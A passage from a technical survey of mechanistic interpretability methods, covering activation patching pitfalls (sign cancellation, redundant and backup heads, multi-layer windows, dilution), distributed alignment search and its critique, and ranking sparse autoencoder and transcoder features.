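*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 7% to 13% sign cancellation on a copying task. This range isn't directly comparable with the 17% on IOI, which is a difference between rankings. The copying task may also leave less room for cancellation. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The corrupted prompt changes only the five repeated words, so patching directly affects activations at only five of the 21 positions.

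Their main results show that the conclusion about a circuit depends on the unit used to test it. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common, and obtained 75 circuits. They tested each circuit in two ways. The edge-level test kept only the selected edges intact, while the source-level test kept every outgoing edge of any unit with at least one selected edge.

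The source-level test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear to work because the test restores edges that the search rejected.

Comparing lists of edges can be just as misleading. Circuits found with words of similar frequency shared on average 39% to 80% of their combined edges, depending on the model, compared with 37% to 76% for words of different frequencies. A reader could conclude from these small but consistent gaps that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

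Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this. They added the edges that appeared in only one frequency range's circuits to the edges shared by all ranges. The added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Only 1% to 2% of these edges were stable when the researchers repeated the search with new words.

The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. They did not test single positions or directions inside a head, so the models could still treat rare and common words differently at those levels.

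### When no single unit has an effect

Interchangeable units are one reason an effect can disappear when an experimenter splits a group. Suppose heads A and B are in the same layer, and the score rises by 1 when a later unit receives the right input from them. The table shows the damage from noising, the recovery from denoising and the interaction between the heads (their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects).

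| How A and B combine | Noising one | Noising both | Interaction | Denoising one | Denoising both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Their effects add | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Patching the whole layer has an effect of 1 in every case, so the layer sweep selects that layer for a finer search. In the first two cases, patching single heads in the wrong direction has no effect.

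Switching from noising to denoising saves even more work when more than two heads are redundant. If any one of three heads is enough, noising has no effect until all three are corrupted, so finding them could mean testing up to 487,344 sets of three in GPT-2 small. Denoising would reveal each of them in a sweep of 144 passes.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies edges by running the same search with noising and with denoising, then comparing the selected edges. It classifies an edge as AND if only noising selects it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do. The two lists of selected edges need to be about the same length, because a much longer noising list will include additive edges that the denoising list leaves out, and the method will mistake them for AND edges.

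An experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small removed one or two edges into the same unit and measured the change in the model's output. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence because noising would probably have already selected any edge that mattered on its own.

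The heads' roles provide better support. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, OR edges into a unit came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same role, while AND edges typically came from heads with different roles.

Circuits found with both noising and denoising varied less between random seeds, and removing one from the model did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the behavior about equally well on their own. Testing a circuit only in isolation therefore won't reveal that half of a redundant pair is missing.

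### Backup heads and counterweights

Backup heads also produce an OR arrangement, but they contribute much more when other heads are disabled. They don't all resemble the heads they replace. Of the eight backup heads for IOI, four attend and copy like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mainly attend to the subject. Searching for heads with the same attention pattern as a known name mover would miss some backup heads.

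*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behavior between layers. When the experimenters disabled one attention layer, a later one appeared to take over its function. As a result, a layer's direct contribution to the output was a much poorer predictor of the effect of disabling it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the actual change in the score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but replacing its output with one from an unrelated prompt lowers the score by only 0.2. The new output contributes almost nothing, so the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. With matched prompts, the change in direct contribution is the difference between the head's direct contributions in the two runs. The experimenter can calculate self-repair for every head in a completed sweep from the saved activations,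 without extra forward passes.

A gap doesn't prove that another head took over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the clean model already contains heads that offset the contributions of others. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the score, and later heads subtract 70% of whatever the name movers add, leaving 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9. Disabling the name movers removes both terms, so the score falls by 0.9 instead of 3.0. This looks like 70% self-repair even though no other head has taken over the name movers' job.

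In this example, disabling the later heads as well would cause no further damage because they have nothing left to subtract, whereas disabling true backups would lower the score further. On IOI, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that seven of the heads it could test followed its predicted response, and all seven were counterweights.

Layer normalization can add to the gap. Removing a head's output may shorten the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up everything that remains. A large gap is therefore a reason to test heads together, but it does not measure how many backup heads there are.

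### Windows of several layers

Some experiments patch several neighboring layers at once. In their 2022 work on causal tracing, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the clean MLP outputs in a window of adjacent layers. Their results suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers.

Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects over the same windows. They patched the outputs at the subject's last token. The highest effect in the middle layers was larger with joint patching for all three window sizes:

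| Layers in the window | Highest joint effect divided by highest sum of single effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers produced only a weak peak around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. When patching restores only one layer, its neighbors still add corrupted information to the residual stream, but patching a window of adjacent layers replaces their outputs too. The layers in a window may also jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone.

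Both explanations resemble the AND case, in which denoising units together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The window's joint effect is real, but it doesn't show that the middle layer is important. A wide window also makes it harder to locate a single strong layer, because that layer contributes to every window that includes it. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

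The type of corruption also affected the result. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared when the subject was replaced with a similar one, such as the Colosseum, instead of being corrupted with noise. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise may put the model in a state unlike any that arose in training, so a strong peak in a noisy, windowed experiment needs to be checked with matched prompts and single layers.

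### When only part of a unit matters

A large effect can also make a unit look more involved than it is, a problem called dilution here. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, and patching its output replaces all of them. If only five dimensions carry the relevant information, the effect may be the same as if all 64 did. The search then returns an entire head, or an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons, when a small part would have been enough.

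Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, address it by choosing units at several levels in one training run. Every layer output, head and neuron has a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations:

$$h = m\,h_{\text{clean}} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's output close to normal and its answer correct, with a penalty for each unit that stays in the circuit. The method then sets each mask to 0 or 1, and removing a layer or head also removes everything inside it. In GPT-2 small, the method trains 55,465 parameters, almost exactly one for each of the 24 layer outputs, 144 heads, 9,216 head dimensions, 36,864 MLP neurons and 9,216 entries in the MLP outputs.

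The resulting circuits show how much of each selected unit was needed. These percentages are calculated from the layer-by-layer counts that Haider and colleagues report:

| Task | Heads kept | Dimensions kept in those heads | MLP layers kept | Neurons kept in those layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 of 144 | 65% | 6 of 12 | 53% | 95.8% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" for a name | 32 of 144 | 61% | 3 of 12 | 36% | 98.4% |
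| Later year | 9 of 144 | 76% | 6 of 12 | 18% | 99.2% |

Dilution was stronger in the MLP layers than in the heads, especially on the later-year task. The figures for heads may understate dilution, because a head's 64 coordinates divide its output arbitrarily and a single meaningful direction may be spread across many of them.

The method can also remove parts that the model normally uses. Its IOI circuit has no heads in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11, which contain eight of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The missing heads include 8.6 and 8.10, two of the four that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The penalty favors removing any part that the rest of the model can do without, so the result is one set of units that works, not a full list of those involved.

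Training all the levels together doesn't rule out cancellation either. Removing the layer with head effects of +3.0, +1.5 and −4.2 would change the score by only 0.3 and would avoid the penalty for everything inside it. The masks might still keep the layer if removing it changed other parts of the model's output.

The method needed much less memory than three alternatives on GPT-2 small, although edge attribution patching was faster:

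| Method | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-granular node pruning | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 72.8 GB |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP, which masks edges and weights | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |

Edge attribution patching used so much memory because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch, which is easy to avoid. The comparison with edge pruning is more informative because edge pruning, like multi-granular pruning, trains masks. Multi-granular pruning was about eight times as fast as edge pruning and used less than a fifth of the memory. It also ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

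On IOI, edge pruning removed 43% of the heads and no MLP layers, while multi-granular pruning removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLP layers. But edge pruning isn't designed to remove whole units, and its circuit stayed closer to the model's normal output, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47. If all the remaining units in the multi-granular circuit are connected, that circuit also has slightly more edges, leaving out 93.7% of them compared with 94.8% for edge pruning.

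### Symptoms and checks

Most of these errors leave a sign that an experimenter can look for in the results of an ordinary search:

| Result | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A layer has a small effect, but gradient estimates for its heads are large | Opposite signs | Patch its heads separately |
| A layer has a large effect, but noising single heads does little | Interchangeable heads | Denoise single heads; noise pairs |
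| A layer has a large effect, but denoising single heads does little | Heads that need each other | Noise single heads |
| A head has a large direct contribution but a small patching effect | Backup heads, counterweights or normalization | Disable the suspected heads together |
| A window has a larger effect than the sum of its layers | Layers that work together | Patch the layers singly and in pairs |

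If the small effects of single heads add up to the layer's effect, the heads may not interact, and the threshold may be too high.

**Compare the net effect with the sum of absolute effects.** The share that cancels within a group is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_u e(u)\right|}{\sum_u |e(u)|}$$

For the three heads at the start of this section, $\kappa$ is 1 − 0.3/8.7 = 0.97. Attribution patching gives signed estimates for all heads at once, so an experimenter can calculate $\kappa$ before rejecting any layer. A high $\kappa$ isn't enough to justify splitting a layer into heads, because twelve unimportant heads with equally small effects and random signs would give a $\kappa$ of about 0.77 on average. The layers to split are those with a large sum of absolute head effects, whatever their net effect.

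Opening a random sample of the rejected units can show whether the coarse step missed any that matter. Suppose a search on Chinchilla opens ten of its 80 attention layers, and seven of the other 70 contain strong heads whose effects cancel. Opening ten of those 70 at random would take 640 passes per prompt pair and find at least one of the seven about 68% of the time. If the sample includes one, the layer step has probably missed others too, and the experimenter should lower the threshold or test every head. In GPT-2 small, opening all eight layers left over from the hand search takes only 96 passes, so there is no need to sample.

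It helps to patch heads in pairs from a short list. A list of ten heads takes 45 passes per prompt pair, one for each pair of heads. Good candidates are heads with similar roles and heads whose direct contribution is much larger than their patching effect. Under noising, patching pairs can still miss a group of three interchangeable heads, so it also helps to disable the whole suspected group and repeat the sweep, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

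Patching in both directions doubles the number of passes, but it is the easiest way to detect larger groups of interchangeable heads. It requires a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for the behavior, such as one with three unrelated names, because symmetric prompts like the John and Mary pair can't distinguish the AND case from the OR case.

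## Going below heads and neurons to subspaces and learned features

An experimenter can patch every layer, head or neuron in a model one at a time, but can't do this for every direction in activation space, because directions form a continuum. Sampling them densely is also impractical. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, it would take more than $10^{48}$ test directions to have one within 60 degrees of every possible direction. Even then, patching a direction 60 degrees from the right one might transfer only a quarter ($\cos^2 60°$) of the difference that matters.

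The experimenter therefore has to train a subspace to produce the effect or use directions from a previously learned dictionary. Either way, the search can return a unit that the model doesn't normally use.

### Patching part of a vector

Work on subspaces usually calls the prompt being run the base and the prompt that supplies the saved activation the source. A subspace patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

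The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the chosen subspace, so the patch replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, $P = vv^\top$. If $P$ is the identity matrix, the patch replaces the whole vector, as in ordinary activation patching. If $P$ keeps some coordinates and sets the others to zero, the patch replaces individual neurons.

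Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a two-dimensional example. A tiny network decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Each neuron mixes both inputs, but the first input alone moves the activation along $v = (0.94, 0.34)$.

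The base (0, 1) has activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 0) has activation (0.94, 0.34). The difference is (1.28, −0.60), and its projection onto $v$ is (0.94, 0.34). The patched activation is (0.60, 1.28), which gives a score of +0.08. This is correct because the first input is now 1 and the second is still 1.

| Patched into the base (0, 1) | Score with source (1, 0) | Score with source (1, 1) |
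|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | −0.52 | +0.08 |
| First neuron | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| Direction $v$ | +0.08 | +0.08 |

Swapping in the first input should give a positive score with either source. Only the patch along $v$ does so both times.

### Learning a subspace by gradient descent

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions when nobody knows them in advance. The experimenter first writes a small algorithm for the task, with a variable that the model might also compute. For IOI, the variable could record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The experimenter also chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions $k$. Training then repeats these steps:

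1. Draw a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. Use the algorithm to calculate the right answer if the variable had its source value and everything else stayed as in the base.
3. Run the source prompt and save its activation at the chosen site.
4. Run the base prompt and patch the current subspace.
5. Compare the output with the answer from step 2, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed.

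The trained object is an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the activation so that its first $k$ coordinates hold the variable. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the patched model's output $N_R(b, s)$ and the algorithm's answer $A(b, s)$:

$$\min_R \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_R(b, s),\, A(b, s)\big)$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with an additional subspace for whatever is irrelevant to the algorithm. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

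Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, where chance was 50%.

A perfect score doesn't show what a subspace represents. In a BERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs, DAS also reached 100% for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". A second search inside that subspace separated it into representations of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. The subspace apparently held the two words and not the relation between them. The same kind of search failed to split the equality variable in the small network.

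### Learning the number of dimensions too

Gradient descent finds the rotation, but the experimenter still has to choose $k$. Trying every value at one site in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations would take 4,096 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with trainable boundaries in a version called Boundless DAS. Coordinate $i$ of the rotated vector gets a weight

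$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $b_1$ and $b_2$ mark where the subspace begins and ends. The patch mixes source and base coordinates in the proportions $m_i$ and $1 - m_i$. Training lowers the temperature $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1, so the weights approach 0 or 1 and the boundaries become sharp.

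Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of judging whether a price lay between two given amounts. An algorithm that checks the lower bound reached an accuracy of 0.90, and one that checks both bounds reached 0.86. Two alternatives reached only 0.70 and 0.72. Alpaca itself answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The variables that training found needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

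They also checked how much of this the search could have produced by chance. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered accuracy at one site from 0.83 to 0.53. In a model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached at most 0.69, about the same as always giving the more common answer (0.66), and the subspaces it found there failed completely on changed prompts. In Alpaca, a subspace trained on one price range worked equally well on another.

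Boundless DAS still needs a separate training run for each layer and position. Wu and colleagues limited their sweep to seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and to the positions from the price onward.

### What a grid of trained subspaces costs

Each run in the Alpaca study took about 1.5 hours on an A100 GPU, and Wu and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds. An 80-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 2,560 combinations of layer and position, so training a subspace at each would take 2,560 × 1.5 × 3 = 11,520 GPU-hours, or 30 days on 16 GPUs.

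Patching the whole residual stream first takes far less compute than training a subspace at every site. One training run went through 20,000 examples three times. Each example needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which take about as much compute as four forward passes, so the run took the equivalent of about 240,000 forward passes. Patching the whole vector at all 2,560 sites on 100 prompt pairs takes 256,000 forward passes, about as much compute as training a single subspace.

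| Search | Subspaces to train per seed | GPU-hours with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer and position | 2,560 | 11,520 |
| Seven layers, every position | 560 | 2,520 |
| Patch the whole stream everywhere, then train at the best 20 sites | 20 | About 92 |

The last row assumes that patching runs at the same speed as training, which is conservative because training also has to keep $R$ orthogonal. The prompt pairs for the first step should differ only in the variable of interest, because a whole-vector patch transfers everything that differs between them.

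Training doesn't always need this much data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, trained a single direction in GPT-2 small on several hundred prompt pairs and found that adding more hardly changed the results. Searching several positions jointly quickly becomes impractical because the rotation matrix, which has 16.8 million entries for one position in Alpaca, would have about 1.7 billion for ten.

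### How a subspace patch can create an effect

The main argument of Makelov, Lange and Nanda is that a subspace patch can change the model's behavior in the expected way through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then back into $x$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

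Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The experimenter patches along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that doesn't involve $h_3$. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, so the direction appears to carry the signal.

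The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to set $h_2$ to a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $h_1$ causally disconnected and one like $h_2$ dormant. Patching either one alone has no effect. The combination with the largest effect gives them equal weight, so a search that maximizes the effect will tend to find it.

MLP layers have enough dimensions for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the 3,072 neuron activations of an MLP layer to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so it maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. When a head sends information to a later head through the stream, the MLP layers in between also receive it. Their activations will probably vary with that information along some direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero, and some other direction will write to the part of the stream that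 the later head reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLP layers between two communicating heads to contain a misleading subspace, whether or not those layers contribute to the computation.

### The test on IOI and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues test a direction $v$ in an MLP layer by splitting it into the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero and the remainder, then patching along each part alone. If the effect disappears without the part that maps to zero, the original patch relied on variation that cannot normally reach the output.

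They applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, with prompt pairs that differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. They used DAS to find one direction in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. Both sites lie between the heads that detect which name to avoid and the name movers. Because no single matrix reads the residual stream, they split its direction into the part that the query matrices of the three name movers can read and the remainder.

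| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
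| Its ignored part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference now favors the wrong name. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when its ignored part was removed, while the direction in the residual stream lost little. Replacing all the MLP layer's neurons slightly increased the logit difference, even though replacing a single direction inside them removed nearly half of it.

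Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP layer with random weights. They gave it the same input as layer 8 and trained a direction in its neurons. They then patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the trained layer. The layer's position in the network was evidently enough to produce the effect without learned weights.

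Alternatively, the real layer may contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel, like those of heads with opposite signs. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely because the cancellation would have to be almost exact, and the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP layer between the communicating heads.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL, where they trained a direction to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Many directions worked, but they stopped working when the ignored part was removed. This may explain why editing a single MLP layer can change a fact even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. A successful edit shows that changing the layer can change the answer, but doesn't show that the model looks up the fact there.

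### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect real facts about distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that do not affect later layers, so even a faithful direction may have a component with no effect on them.

They demonstrate this on the toy network, where the third hidden value carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), should therefore pass the test. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction.

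The number depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Projecting onto a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives the full 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the output of this network reads only one direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction scores 2.6, higher than the true one. So neither version of the test can separate the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. The objection is weaker for GPT-2 small, where $W_{\text{out}}$ reads 768 directions and the test gave clearly different results at the two sites.

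The second objection is that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. On IOI, the model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces them to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues point out that a large percentage fall can be trivial if the model was barely confident to begin with, but that is not the case here. Four heads write the name-position signal, so an effect this large from a single part of the network deserves attention even if it rarely changes the answer.

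Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and may not work for any other fact. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem, because its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

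### When the information is spread over several heads

The reply also contains a DAS sweep of IOI, which shows how a finer unit can make a variable harder to find. Wu and colleagues trained one direction at each of several sites at the last token. Accuracy was 11% for the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% for layer 8's attention output and 69% for the residual stream leaving layer 8. This agrees with the earlier finding that heads in layers 7 and 8 write the name-position signal.

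When Wu and colleagues trained a direction inside each head of layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Accuracy stayed below 20% even when they combined heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two known to carry the signal. They conclude that the information is spread over all the heads.

The choice of score probably explains part of this result. Accuracy counts only patches that change the answer, but patching one head may shift the logit difference substantially without changing the answer. In the TransformerLens tutorial, ordinary patching scored by logit difference ranked heads 8.6 and 8.10 among the ten strongest. Experiments that train subspaces inside single heads should therefore record the logit difference as well as accuracy. If every head scores near zero but the whole layer doesn't, the next step is to train one subspace across several heads.

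### Features from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the continuum of directions into a list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon(h)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Most $f_i$ are zero for any given vector. Patching a feature adds $\big(f_i(h_{\text{source}}) - f_i(h_{\text{base}})\big)\,d_i$ to the base activation.

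Suppose GPT-2 small had a dictionary of 24,576 features at each of its 12 layers, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and about 60 were active at each position. The 15-token John and Mary prompt would then have 4.4 million combinations of feature, layer and position. Patching a feature has no effect if it is inactive in both runs or if it is at one of the ten positions before the prompts differ. That leaves five positions, each with at most 120 features per layer that are active in at least one run, so there are at most 12 × 5 × 120 = 7,200 candidates. Patching each one is feasible on a single prompt pair, but would take 720,000 forward passes on 100 pairs.

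Researchers therefore usually rank features with attribution patching. The sparse feature circuits method, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for SAE features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, do it for cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP layer from its input through sparse features, and in the cross-layer version each feature can also write to later layers. The estimate adds up these contributions:

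$$\hat{e}(f, t) = \sum_s \Delta a_f(t)\; W_f^{(s)} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_s(t)}$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the change in the feature's activation at position $t$, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes at site $s$.

Chen and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing features on IOI. They kept the top 50 or 200 features per prompt, counting a feature once at each position, and measured how far the output moved from the original model's (KL divergence, where lower is better):

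| How the features were chosen | Llama-3.2-1B, 50 | Llama-3.2-1B, 200 | Gemma-2 2B, 50 | Gemma-2 2B, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| The same, adjusted for interactions | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Patching single features | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Largest activation | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

Ranking features by patching them one at a time worked at least as well as plain attribution for the first 50 features, then almost stopped improving. Only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any measured effect, so the order of the rest was arbitrary. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of measured effects to redundancy between features. But redundancy makes effects small, rarely exactly zero, so rounding or a cutoff in the procedure may have contributed. The gradients still ranked the features with smaller effects usefully.

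The adjusted version patches features near the cutoff together with some of the selected ones and promotes those that add more in combination. In Llama, it recovered a feature for words that start with "J", which strengthened a later feature for given names and overlapped with a separate feature for the name "Jacob". Dictionaries can therefore contain interchangeable features, just as a layer can contain interchangeable heads.

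Matching the best 100 features selected this way took about 4,000 randomly chosen active ones. But the selected features didn't account for the whole behavior. With 200 features, the restricted model recovered 43% of the logit difference in Llama and 55% in Gemma.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

If an experimenter patches every SAE feature at a site, the base prompt's error term stays in place. Any information in the error is then missing from the search. Attribution patching can estimate how much this matters. With $g$ for the gradient of the score at the site, the estimate for the whole vector is

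$$\Delta h \cdot g = \sum_i \Delta f_i\; d_i \cdot g \;+\; \Delta\varepsilon \cdot g$$

If the whole vector has an estimated effect of 2.0 and the features add up to 1.4, the other 0.6 comes from the reconstruction error. Sparse feature circuits therefore keep the error as a separate unit. The experimenter can patch the error alone to measure its effect exactly. A large effect means the dictionary is missing something the task requires, so a list of features would be an incomplete explanation.

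Transcoders have a similar error in the MLP output. They also replace only MLP layers, so their features don't show how attention heads compute which positions to attend to.

A feature that points in the right direction may still have no effect. Based on experiments with toy models, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that an SAE can contain the right direction without activating it when the corresponding property is present. It recommends intervening on each feature and computing the ratio of the effect on its intended target to the effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 would mean the feature has no specific role.

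### Learned subspaces, features and neurons on MIB

The second track of *MIB* compares these units. Each method must locate where a model stores a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For most tasks, the score is the share of patches that produce the expected answer. DAS performed best, while SAE features were no better than neurons.

Part of DAS's lead comes from training directions for the variable itself, with an objective close to the benchmark's score. An SAE learns its dictionary without reference to the variable, and the benchmark then trains a mask to choose among the existing features. This explains why DAS should beat SAE features, but not why SAE features fail to beat neurons. Reconstruction error is one possible reason, because patching every neuron transfers the whole activation, while patching every SAE feature leaves the base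 prompt's reconstruction error in place.

Later results suggest that the dictionary matters more than the lack of supervision. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and learns separate directions in each. With the same kind of mask, these units consistently beat the unsupervised alternatives on two of the benchmark's tasks and often came close to supervised methods. Arad and colleagues report that methods with nonlinear transformations substantially improved results on this track in the 2025 MIB shared task.

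A method can score higher without finding a variable that the model uses, because a more flexible transformation has more ways to create the effect it is trained to produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that training objectives inflate the effects of learned subspaces, and compares every method with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. *MIB* also reports this patch, but as one of its baselines.

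A subspace result may be valid even when patching the subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole unit. On IOI, patching the learned direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream, and the direction still passed the test for ignored dimensions. The rest of the vector may contain information that works against the change. A large subspace effect is more suspicious when patching the whole unit has no effect, as in MLP layer 8.

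Methods should also be compared using the same number of dimensions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) gives its own method the same number of dimensions as DAS at each site and includes a random subspace of that size as a floor. Its scores come from a single seed, and repeating one experiment three times gave a spread of ±0.9 percentage points, so differences of about a point between methods are not worth interpreting.

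### When to stop at heads or neurons

Searching for a subspace makes sense when a larger unit has a clear effect and the experimenter wants to know which information inside it causes that effect. Someone who only needs to know which heads move the name information in IOI can stop at the heads. Even if few of a head's dimensions matter, searching further is useful only if the question depends on what those dimensions represent.

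DAS also requires a specific variable and enough varied prompts to hold some out for testing the result. If the researcher has no variable in mind, a dictionary is the better choice, provided one exists for that site and its error has little effect on the task. If neither method's requirements are met, the search should stop at heads or neurons.

The larger unit should also be stable, because a search can return one of many interchangeable sets of edges. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, a core of edges shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the models with more than 70 million parameters. Looking for features inside the units of that core is reasonable, but explaining an edge that disappears when the search is repeated is of little use.

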